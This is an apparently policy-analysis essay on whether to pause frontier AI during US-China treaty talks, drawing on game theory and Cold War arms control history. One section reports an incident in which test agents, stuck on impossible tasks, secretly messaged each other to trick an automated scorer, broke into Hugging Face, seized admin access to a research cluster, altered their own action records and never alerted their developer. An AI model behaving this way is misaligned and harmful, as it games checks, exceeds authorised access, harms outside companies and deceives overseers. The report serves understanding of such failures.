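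The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for slower development. Leading companies might profit from an agreement if it keeps out new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. If he is right, Anthropic has a selfish reason to support a treaty.

The US government can also overrule a company quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them from all customers in response. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the July attack, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

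These examples show that companies can set aside commercial interests for a while. But neither company gave up a line of research, and Anthropic had released the two models five days after it published its argument for a pause. Military and intelligence agencies are likely to be harder to persuade. The Fudan researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. An agency that depends on such a model will see a treaty as the loss of a weapon, and money will not compensate for that loss.

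### The rival sees bad faith

A government can't observe its rival's intentions, so it must infer them from the rival's actions. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington sincerely wants an agreement. It also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a sincere government would continue its research during the talks, perhaps as insurance, and a 95 percent chance that an insincere one would. If Washington continues, Beijing's estimate that it is sincere falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or about 39 percent. If Washington visibly stops, the estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 89 percent.

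With these invented numbers, continuing does only modest damage to trust because most governments would continue whether or not they were sincere. The larger loss is the trust that a halt would have created. But much of that gain disappears if an insincere government can fake a halt. If Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an insincere Washington would announce a halt and carry on in secret, the announcement raises its estimate that Washington is sincere only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05 + 0.3), or about 53 percent.

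Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that races can persuade its rival that holding back is hopeless, which would make the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues add that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but may start if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

Calls for restraint also arouse suspicion. In June the Fudan University researchers interpreted Anthropic's proposed pause as a way to promote the company before it sold shares. They pointed out that a company can also use evidence of danger to advertise its technical skill to investors, and that Amodei hadn't signed a widely supported 2023 call for a six-month pause. They noted that the company's two main limits on military use, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons, don't restrict most foreign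 military and intelligence work. They also warned that states could use a pause led by companies as a tool in their competition with each other.

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that by September Chinese officials were dismissing American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Amodei had made this easy by writing in an essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. American opponents of arms control expect China to sign an agreement and then obstruct its enforcement, and Trump fears that China would use a slowdown to catch up.

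Even if both continuing the research and calling for a pause look like tricks, an actual halt would address a large part of the Fudan researchers' complaint, which concerns the gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct. They note that the company offered only a vague willingness to take part in a pause, kept releasing models and worked with intelligence agencies. A halt wouldn't remove the suspicion that a leader who proposes one wants to stay ahead.

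### An accident happens first

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest independent account of what went wrong, reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to write the report.

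Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible and looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents altered records of their own actions on a small scale. The agents often recognised that breaking into a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but none alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

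OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but did not affect its customers' data. None of this helped the agents, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

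OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents were attacking another company. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have seen a cyberattack coming from American computers, and the US government could not have explained it.

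The incident shows that current agents can cooperate to get around controls without a human telling them to. It doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake or could have resisted being shut down, and OpenAI was able to stop the tests. METR's data also missed a small part of the agents' activity, and the investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

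The attack happened during testing, which many versions of a halt would allow. But OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. A halt on building in the spring would have prevented this model, while better isolation during testing might have prevented the attack without any halt.

An accident can also help the talks, since a small one may persuade governments to act when years of argument have failed. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But nobody can choose how large an accident will be, and a government that believes its rival caused one on purpose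 may leave the talks.

Supporters of fast development also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that future models may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for danger are also of little use if nobody is willing to stop development when a model fails them.

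### The argument against racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as assuming that developers can build AGI soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who builds it first, and that a rival is racing or will race. They start by granting these assumptions, then change the payoffs one step at a time.

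| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Add doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects several ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems might seize power, a person might use them to seize it, or a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Societies might also break down under a series of shocks, or gradually hand control to machines. Making AI systems follow their instructions would directly solve only the first problem. Solving the others depends on laws, institutions and diplomacy, which take time.

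The next change lowers the value of winning. A country at the thirtieth level of AI capability might dominate one at the fifteenth, but perhaps not one at the twenty-ninth, and a rival can use theft or sabotage to stay close. The last change raises the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation could reduce the risks and the chance of war. This turns the prisoner's dilemma at the top of the table into an assurance game.

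Racing is no longer strictly dominant in the third row, where the paper says it stops being the dominant strategy, but a cautious government would still race. Racing gives the same result as restraint if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races. The conclusion changes only in the last row, where holding back is better if the chance that the rival does the same is above one third. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, but the order of the outcomes leads to the same problem. The benefits of cooperation in the last row depend on checks and penalties that don't yet exist while the agreement is being negotiated.

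The paper leaves open another way to reach its conclusion. If a race between two countries is worse for each of them than losing to the other, the third column should be lower than the last, and holding back makes sense even against a rival that races. Whether someone accepts this depends on how likely they think a race is to end in catastrophe and how bad a rival's victory would be.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) applies the argument to relations between the United States and China. It has six main premises.

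1. AI may surpass people within a few decades and then improve very quickly. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.
2. If governments believe that the first to build such a system will dominate the world, each has a reason to hurry.
3. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.
4. A race makes war more likely by encouraging countries to automate military decisions and by making them unsure who is stronger. A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind may attack first.
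5. A race takes time and effort away from safety, so that people may lose control of the technology whichever country is ahead.
6. China is not clearly racing yet, so the United States can still avoid provoking it.

The third premise is a weak reason to stop, since a country that holds back can also lose. The authors themselves have doubts about the fourth, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because both countries have nuclear weapons, which would make an attack on a rival's data centres extremely dangerous. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI improving itself rapidly. The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which the July attack supports somewhat by showing how a company in a competitive industry can miss warning signs.

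The sixth premise is the most likely to go out of date. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no real race because governments invested little in advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies gave many models away. A year later the Pentagon had models from several companies on classified networks, and the US government had shown that it would bar foreigners from using others. Rendall and colleagues cited looser American chip controls as further evidence that there was no consistent race, but the government tightened those controls in November.

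Both papers are about racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as development driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. A country can continue its research without racing in this sense, so the papers' arguments are stronger against research at full speed than against slower, more careful work.

### Could faster progress calm relations?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps took the opposite view in "Racing toward clarity", a chapter in a 2025 collection on the AGI race from the research organisation RAND. She argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter, along with several other works, on the possibility that AGI would give governments better information, help them monitor arms agreements and make misjudgements less likely.

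Uncertainty is dangerous because a government that doesn't know what its rival's AI can do may prepare for the worst, and two governments that each expect to win a war are more likely to fight one. If the technology turned out to be less decisive than they feared, learning this sooner would spare them years of suspicion. They could also examine the systems they were negotiating over.

The country that does the research learns the results first, and if it is in a hurry, it has good reason to keep them secret. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count aircraft or missiles, and that current tests of them are imprecise. A faster programme could leave the rival knowing less about the balance of power than it did before. If the technology did prove decisive, both governments would find out just when the one behind had the strongest reason to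 attack. Testing existing models and showing the rival the results would provide some of the information that new research would, without first building a more dangerous system.

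## What happened when states kept building weapons while they negotiated?

In five well-documented cases during the Cold War, the United States continued to develop or build a weapon during talks that might have limited it. It eventually gave up three of these weapons, wholly or in large part, and kept the other two.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. He planned 12 sites. The first two would protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana, and some of the later ones would defend cities. The Soviet Union already had a smaller system around Moscow.

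Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade limits on the Safeguard missile defense system for limits on Soviet offensive missiles, according to declassified records in Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Many senators thought the system would feed the arms race or not work. In August 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew saved it by breaking a tie in the Senate. A year later, senators voted 52 to 47 against cutting $322.2 million for additional sites, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*.

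In January 1970, two months after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened, the Department of State told the White House that it did not think delaying the second phase of the Safeguard programme would seriously weaken the American position, as long as construction of the first phase continued. But it warned that a rejection by Congress might reduce the Soviet incentive to negotiate "almost to the vanishing point".

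In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each country's ABM defenses to its capital. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped him get money for more sites. The Soviet delegation liked the idea, and that summer Moscow proposed a separate ABM agreement. Kissinger turned it down. According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, he thought an early ABM agreement would leave him unable to restrain the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. In a taped conversation the following February, which appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, he told Nixon that they could have had such an agreement in August, and blamed the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, for calling it an election stunt.

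For the next year the United States asked for more than it had first proposed. In March 1971 it suggested four sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union, which the Soviet negotiators thought absurd. It later reduced its request to three and then two. Nixon wanted the four-site offer to match his budget requests to Congress. Tal notes in *SALT Begins* that Nixon and Kissinger had presented the second phase of Safeguard as designed to fit any agreement and not obstruct one. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He kept them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

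The two countries signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 (Lang, 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each, and Congress soon closed the American one. Alongside the treaty, a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union.

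People who believe weapons programmes work as bargaining chips regard this as their best case. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements and said that the Russians had worried most about defences while the Americans worried about offensive missiles. Moscow had long insisted on settling ABM systems first, but in April 1971 it conceded that offensive limits could be discussed before the ABM agreement was complete.

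Another possible explanation for the treaty is that both governments agreed to give up defences that neither expected to work. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had scaled back its defences around Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm them. Kissinger's staff estimated in January 1971 that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence at all. The *Special SALT Brief*, a set of briefing notes from May 1972, conceded that Congress would not pay for the full system under any circumstances.

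Two years before the ABM Treaty was signed, Moscow had accepted a stricter limit than the one in the treaty. After that, further work on Safeguard can have gained the United States at most the freeze on offensive missiles. In return, the United States put off an ABM agreement for almost two years, and during that time it deployed a weapon that made the freeze much less valuable.

The treaty also allowed some research. Nixon told his negotiators to seek a ban on deploying lasers and other new kinds of missile defence, and on developing or testing any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. But he wanted to allow research on lasers at fixed sites on land, and he forbade detailed discussion of future systems so that the Soviet delegation would not notice the American interest in them. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's government interpreted the treaty's wording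 loosely to allow work on space-based defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Multiple warheads

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. If each carries eight, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 250 missiles, which gives both countries a reason to fire first in a crisis.

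The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. Officials said the new warheads would penetrate Soviet missile defences and increase American firepower cheaply. Smith, who also headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out in 1969 that a freeze on Soviet defences would remove the threat that largely justified the programme. His agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads. He proposed that both countries "stop where we are" on missiles and missile defences.

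There was little time to agree on a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), because satellites and radar could detect flight tests but couldn't count the warheads inside a finished missile. After the tests, only on-site inspectors could have verified a ban, and Moscow refused to admit them. The United States had tested MIRVs on its Minuteman missile seven times by June 1969 and planned 21 more tests over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970.

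In April 1970, as negotiators prepared to meet in Vienna, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Two Republicans, John Sherman Cooper and Edward Brooke, sponsored it. The Democratic leadership supported it, arguing that any new deployment "would complicate the SALT negotiations" (Congressional Record, 1970).

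Nixon did not want to trade away MIRVs. In October 1969 he told Kissinger they were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". To satisfy the Senate, Kissinger devised an offer he expected Moscow to refuse. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because the Americans had almost finished their tests and could have gone on producing, while the Soviet Union could have used the time to test. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger teasing him for suggesting a ban on something only the Americans had.

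The US Air Force deployed its first Minuteman missiles with three independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in June 1970, although Kieninger dates the first deployment to 1971 or 1972. SALT I did not limit MIRVs. The Soviet Union tested its own in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974, so the American lead in deployed MIRVs lasted about four years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

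Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to limit the Soviet programme. At one point he asked Moscow to freeze its MIRV tests on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed, and he admitted to the secretary of defense that this position was so cynical it embarrassed him. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each country, more than either then had.

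On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Michael Krepon thinks Kissinger probably had thought them through, because in July 1970 he wrote Nixon a memo about the danger to American missiles once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. According to Krepon, Kissinger considered MIRVs a necessary answer to the 200 to 300 missiles Moscow was deploying each year.

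A moratorium might also have failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in 1969 that it meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty. That June, the CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. Kissinger later claimed that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's proposal, because Nixon would not let him make it. But continuing the American programme did not persuade Moscow to hold back.

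Some historians think restraint was never the purpose. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, argues that American leaders used the talks largely to steer nuclear competition toward areas where the United States led. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes a wider group of scholars who question whether Washington wanted stability from SALT. The 1972 briefing notes support their doubts, since the notes praise the agreement for interrupting Soviet programmes without affecting American work on MIRVs. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer treats the ABM Treaty as serving several aims at once, including advantage. His account is a better explanation of why Nixon kept MIRVs than the idea that they were a bargaining chip. But the strategy was not very successful even as a way to gain an advantage, because the advantage was gone within a few years and the danger to American silos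 remained.

### Cruise missiles at sea

SALT I did not cover cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly low and carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. Within weeks of the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range version for submarines, one of several new programmes he said the country needed for its security and for the next round of talks. In 1973, when parts of the Pentagon showed little interest in long-range cruise missiles, Kissinger urged the Pentagon to continue the work so he would have something to trade.

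Kissinger had saved the cruise missile programme as a bargaining chip, but the navy came to value the weapon. It was cheap, and with a conventional warhead it let a ship attack targets far inland without risking a pilot. By the time negotiators needed a concession, the United States no longer wanted to trade the missile away. Kieninger describes how the second round of SALT stalled in 1975 and 1976 over how to count American cruise missiles and whether a new Soviet bomber was a strategic weapon.

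A protocol to the 1979 SALT II treaty would have barred the United States and the Soviet Union, until the end of 1981, from deploying sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The protocol would still have allowed testing, but the treaty never entered into force. In December 1982, *The bargaining chip theory*, a Christian Science Monitor article by a former participant in the negotiations, reported American plans for more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles of all kinds. The US Navy began deploying nuclear-armed Tomahawk cruise missiles in 1984, and the Soviet Union deployed a similar missile a few years later.

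The United States and the Soviet Union excluded sea-launched cruise missiles from the START treaty they signed in 1991. In separate political declarations, each promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones. Later that year, President George H. W. Bush removed the nuclear cruise missiles from American ships as part of a series of reciprocal pledges, but the navy kept the conventional Tomahawk, which it had just used in the Gulf War.

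The idea of a bargaining chip may not be to blame. The United States had good military reasons to want cruise missiles and would probably have built them anyway. Verification was also difficult. The nuclear and conventional versions looked alike, and a submarine could fire either from a torpedo tube, so a serious limit would have required inspectors aboard warships, which the US Navy did not want. General-purpose AI models pose a similar verification problem because they have both harmless and harmful uses.

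### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. On 12 December 1979, NATO governments responded by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983, of which 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. They also decided that the United States would meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on such weapons. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

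Moscow began to shift its position before NATO had any new missiles in place to trade. During a walk in the woods near Geneva in July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise that would have allowed each country 75 launchers in Europe and kept the Pershing II out. Both governments rejected it. That December the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce his missiles in Europe to 162, the number that Britain and France had, if the Americans deployed none.

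The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983. The next day, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, and negotiations did not resume for more than a year. As the new missiles arrived in the West, Moscow responded by moving shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Earlier in November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, had alarmed at least part of the Soviet leadership, though historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

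Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, and each had inspected the other's bases.

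Supporters of the 1979 decision point out that NATO got better terms by waiting. The 1982 compromise would have left missiles on both sides, while the INF Treaty left none. Gorbachev later wrote that deploying the SS-20 had been a reckless mistake and compared the Pershing II to a pistol at the Soviet Union's head. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that arms control can offset an enemy's strengths. The INF Treaty fits his argument well, since Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington.

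The rival explanation is that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. He wanted to cut military spending and thought security depended on the other side feeling safe, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 strengthened his fear of nuclear war. The American missiles had been arriving since late 1983, but neither Andropov nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, had accepted the zero option. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev demanded that Reagan confine research on space-based missile defence to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to reach an agreement on the missiles in Europe without that condition.

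The INF Treaty probably depended on both the American missiles and Gorbachev. If the United States had not deployed the Pershing II and its cruise missiles, Gorbachev would have had to scrap Soviet missiles in return for a promise, and his generals might have stopped him. Under another Soviet leader, both sides might have kept their missiles for many more years. NATO could not have predicted in 1979 that a reformer would lead the Soviet Union six years later, so the success was partly luck. The treaty also took eight years, a long time to keep building a technology that improves as fast as AI.

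### Binary chemical weapons

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration asked Congress for money to produce binary chemical weapons, which hold two less poisonous chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. They are safer to store than shells already full of nerve gas. The administration argued that the old stockpile was decaying and that Moscow would not accept a verified ban unless the United States could modernise its own arsenal. In 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush twice broke a tie in the Senate in favour of production. The House of Representatives opposed the funding, and Congress approved it only in 1985, with conditions.

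The administration also sent Bush to Geneva in April 1984 with a draft treaty that would ban all chemical weapons and require inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union at first objected that the inspections were too intrusive. In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and in August his government accepted mandatory inspections on demand. American factories didn't begin making binary shells until that December, so production can't have caused either concession, though the decision to fund it may have.

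On 1 June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop producing chemical weapons and cut each country's stockpile to 5,000 tons. The accord never entered into force, but the United States stopped making binary weapons that year. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 130 countries signed in January 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy their stocks.

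American officials could claim that the programme had done what they promised. But Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on inspections in other negotiations too, and Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran and its own Kurds had shown both governments that these weapons were spreading to countries they could not control. The binary programme was also in trouble. One of its main weapons, the Bigeye bomb, had performed badly in tests, and in 1990 two American chemical companies refused to sell the army an ingredient for the shells. The programme even hindered the negotiations for a while, because in 1989 the Bush administration wanted to keep making binary weapons for some years after a treaty took effect.

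The convention also had a serious failure. In the early 1990s, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed that Soviet laboratories had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, and that the work had continued after Gorbachev's announcement. Britain accused Russia of using one of them in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. By then, Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons under international inspection.

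### What separated the chips that governments traded

| Weapon | What officials said it would buy or provide | What the Soviet Union did | What the agreements limited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Limits on Soviet offensive missiles | Accepted defence of capitals only in 1970, and talks on an offensive freeze in 1971 | Two ABM sites each, later one | Mostly traded |
| MIRVs | A way through Soviet defences and more firepower | Tested its own in 1973 and deployed them in 1974 | Nothing in SALT I, and a high ceiling in later talks | Kept |
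| Sea-launched cruise missiles | Concessions in the next round of SALT | Built a similar missile | A temporary ban that never took effect, then a declared ceiling of 880 | Kept |
| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles | Removal of the SS-20 | Walked out in 1983 and returned in 1985 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Traded |
| Binary chemical weapons | A verified ban | Announced a halt and accepted inspections in 1987 | All chemical weapons | Traded |

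The count of three trades in five cases makes the record look better than it was. The former negotiator in The Christian Science Monitor wrote that supporters of virtually every strategic weapon during the SALT decade had at some time called it a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of these weapons in quantity except missile defences. He was writing before the INF Treaty and the chemical weapons accord, both of which came after Gorbachev took power. Bresler and Gray (1977) examined the practice in *The bargaining chip and SALT*, and it still has advocates. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, argues for gaining this kind of leverage over Russia and China.

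The weapons that the United States traded away had weak support. Safeguard and the binary shells each needed a vice president's vote to survive, and hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the missiles NATO deployed there. By contrast, the Pentagon was attached to MIRVs and came to like cruise missiles. A government that wants to trade away a weapons programme needs enough support to convince its rival that the programme will go ahead, but not so much that it cannot give the programme up. Advanced AI has investors, commercial customers and military users, so it looks more like the cruise missile than like Safeguard.

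It also helped when the rival had something comparable to give up. The Soviet Union had a missile defence around Moscow, the SS-20 and a large stock of chemical weapons, but it had no MIRVs to trade when the United States was ready to deploy them. When one country is ahead, it is reluctant to trade away its lead, and its rival is reluctant to accept a freeze that preserves that lead. Moscow rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was well behind in missiles. This is a reason to doubt that a larger American lead in AI would make an agreement easier.

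In 1979 NATO announced what it would build and that it was willing to negotiate, and within two years the United States had said exactly what it wanted in exchange for stopping. With Safeguard, the United States raised its demands after Moscow had accepted a simpler arrangement, and then had to lower them again. The United States never meant its offer on MIRVs to succeed. A government that wants to use AI research as a bargaining chip would therefore have to say in advance which work it would stop and what it wants in return, and neither Washington nor Beijing has done so.

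Successful limits also applied to things the other side could observe. Satellites could photograph the huge radars at a missile defence site. Inspectors could count INF missiles and watch crews destroy them, but nobody can do that with research results. Even so, the knowledge of how to build the missiles survived. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Sixteen days later, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

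A MIRV ban is the closest of these precedents to a limit on AI research because it would have restricted a technology still under development. American intelligence could have verified the ban while the Soviet Union still needed visible flight tests. After the tests, each side knew how to build the weapon and could no longer see how many warheads the other's missiles carried. An agreement on AI would face the same problem if negotiators waited until the dangerous capability existed.

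## What happened when states stopped before a treaty was signed?

Negotiators who fear that a technology will advance faster than the talks can ask governments to stop first and settle the terms later. Several governments stopped nuclear tests in 1958 and again in the 1990s. The United States stopped its biological weapons programme in 1969, and Iran stopped part of its nuclear programme in 2013. A treaty or a fuller agreement followed each time, but the 1958 halt collapsed before the negotiators had finished.

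### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop if nobody else tested. The United States was about to begin its own series and went ahead. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

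The halt was to begin on 31 October, together with negotiations on a permanent ban. All three countries hurried through more tests in the last weeks, and the Soviet Union set off two more in early November. The three then went nearly three years without a full-scale test, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes, although they had no inspectors in one another's territory. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, from the end of 1959 the United States no longer promised not to test, but only to give public notice before it tested again. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

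Some weapons research continued. In *Hydronuclear Experiments*, Thorn and Westervelt describe how scientists at Los Alamos set off nuclear assemblies that released almost no nuclear energy. The scientists were looking for weapons that might explode by accident, and they found several with safety problems. They could fix some of these problems only after full testing resumed.

The negotiations stalled over inspections. The United States wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the visits. In January 1959 American scientists announced that new data made underground tests much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion. The American figures overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several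 years.

The Soviet Union later gave up the veto, and by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had the outline of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would suspend voluntarily. The leaders still had to agree on the number of inspections and the length of that suspension. They might have settled both questions at the Paris summit, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

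On 5 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Chinese deputy premier of plans to resume nuclear testing, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961). Moscow announced its decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb 49 hours later, Time magazine reported. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests within two weeks, but the United States could not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. The United States had dismantled most of its test infrastructure after 1958, according to a history by Ogle, a senior scientist in the American test programme.

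In his March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, published by the White House, Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared nuclear tests for many months while it negotiated. He vowed never again to offer an "uninspected moratorium". The evidence supports much of his complaint. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that in April 1961 the American delegation reported no Soviet movement on any point, and Kennedy's disarmament adviser concluded that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt agreement. But Washington was considering preparations too. A July 1961 plan in *Memorandum by the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* allowed for Kennedy to authorise quiet stand-by work for tests in 1962.

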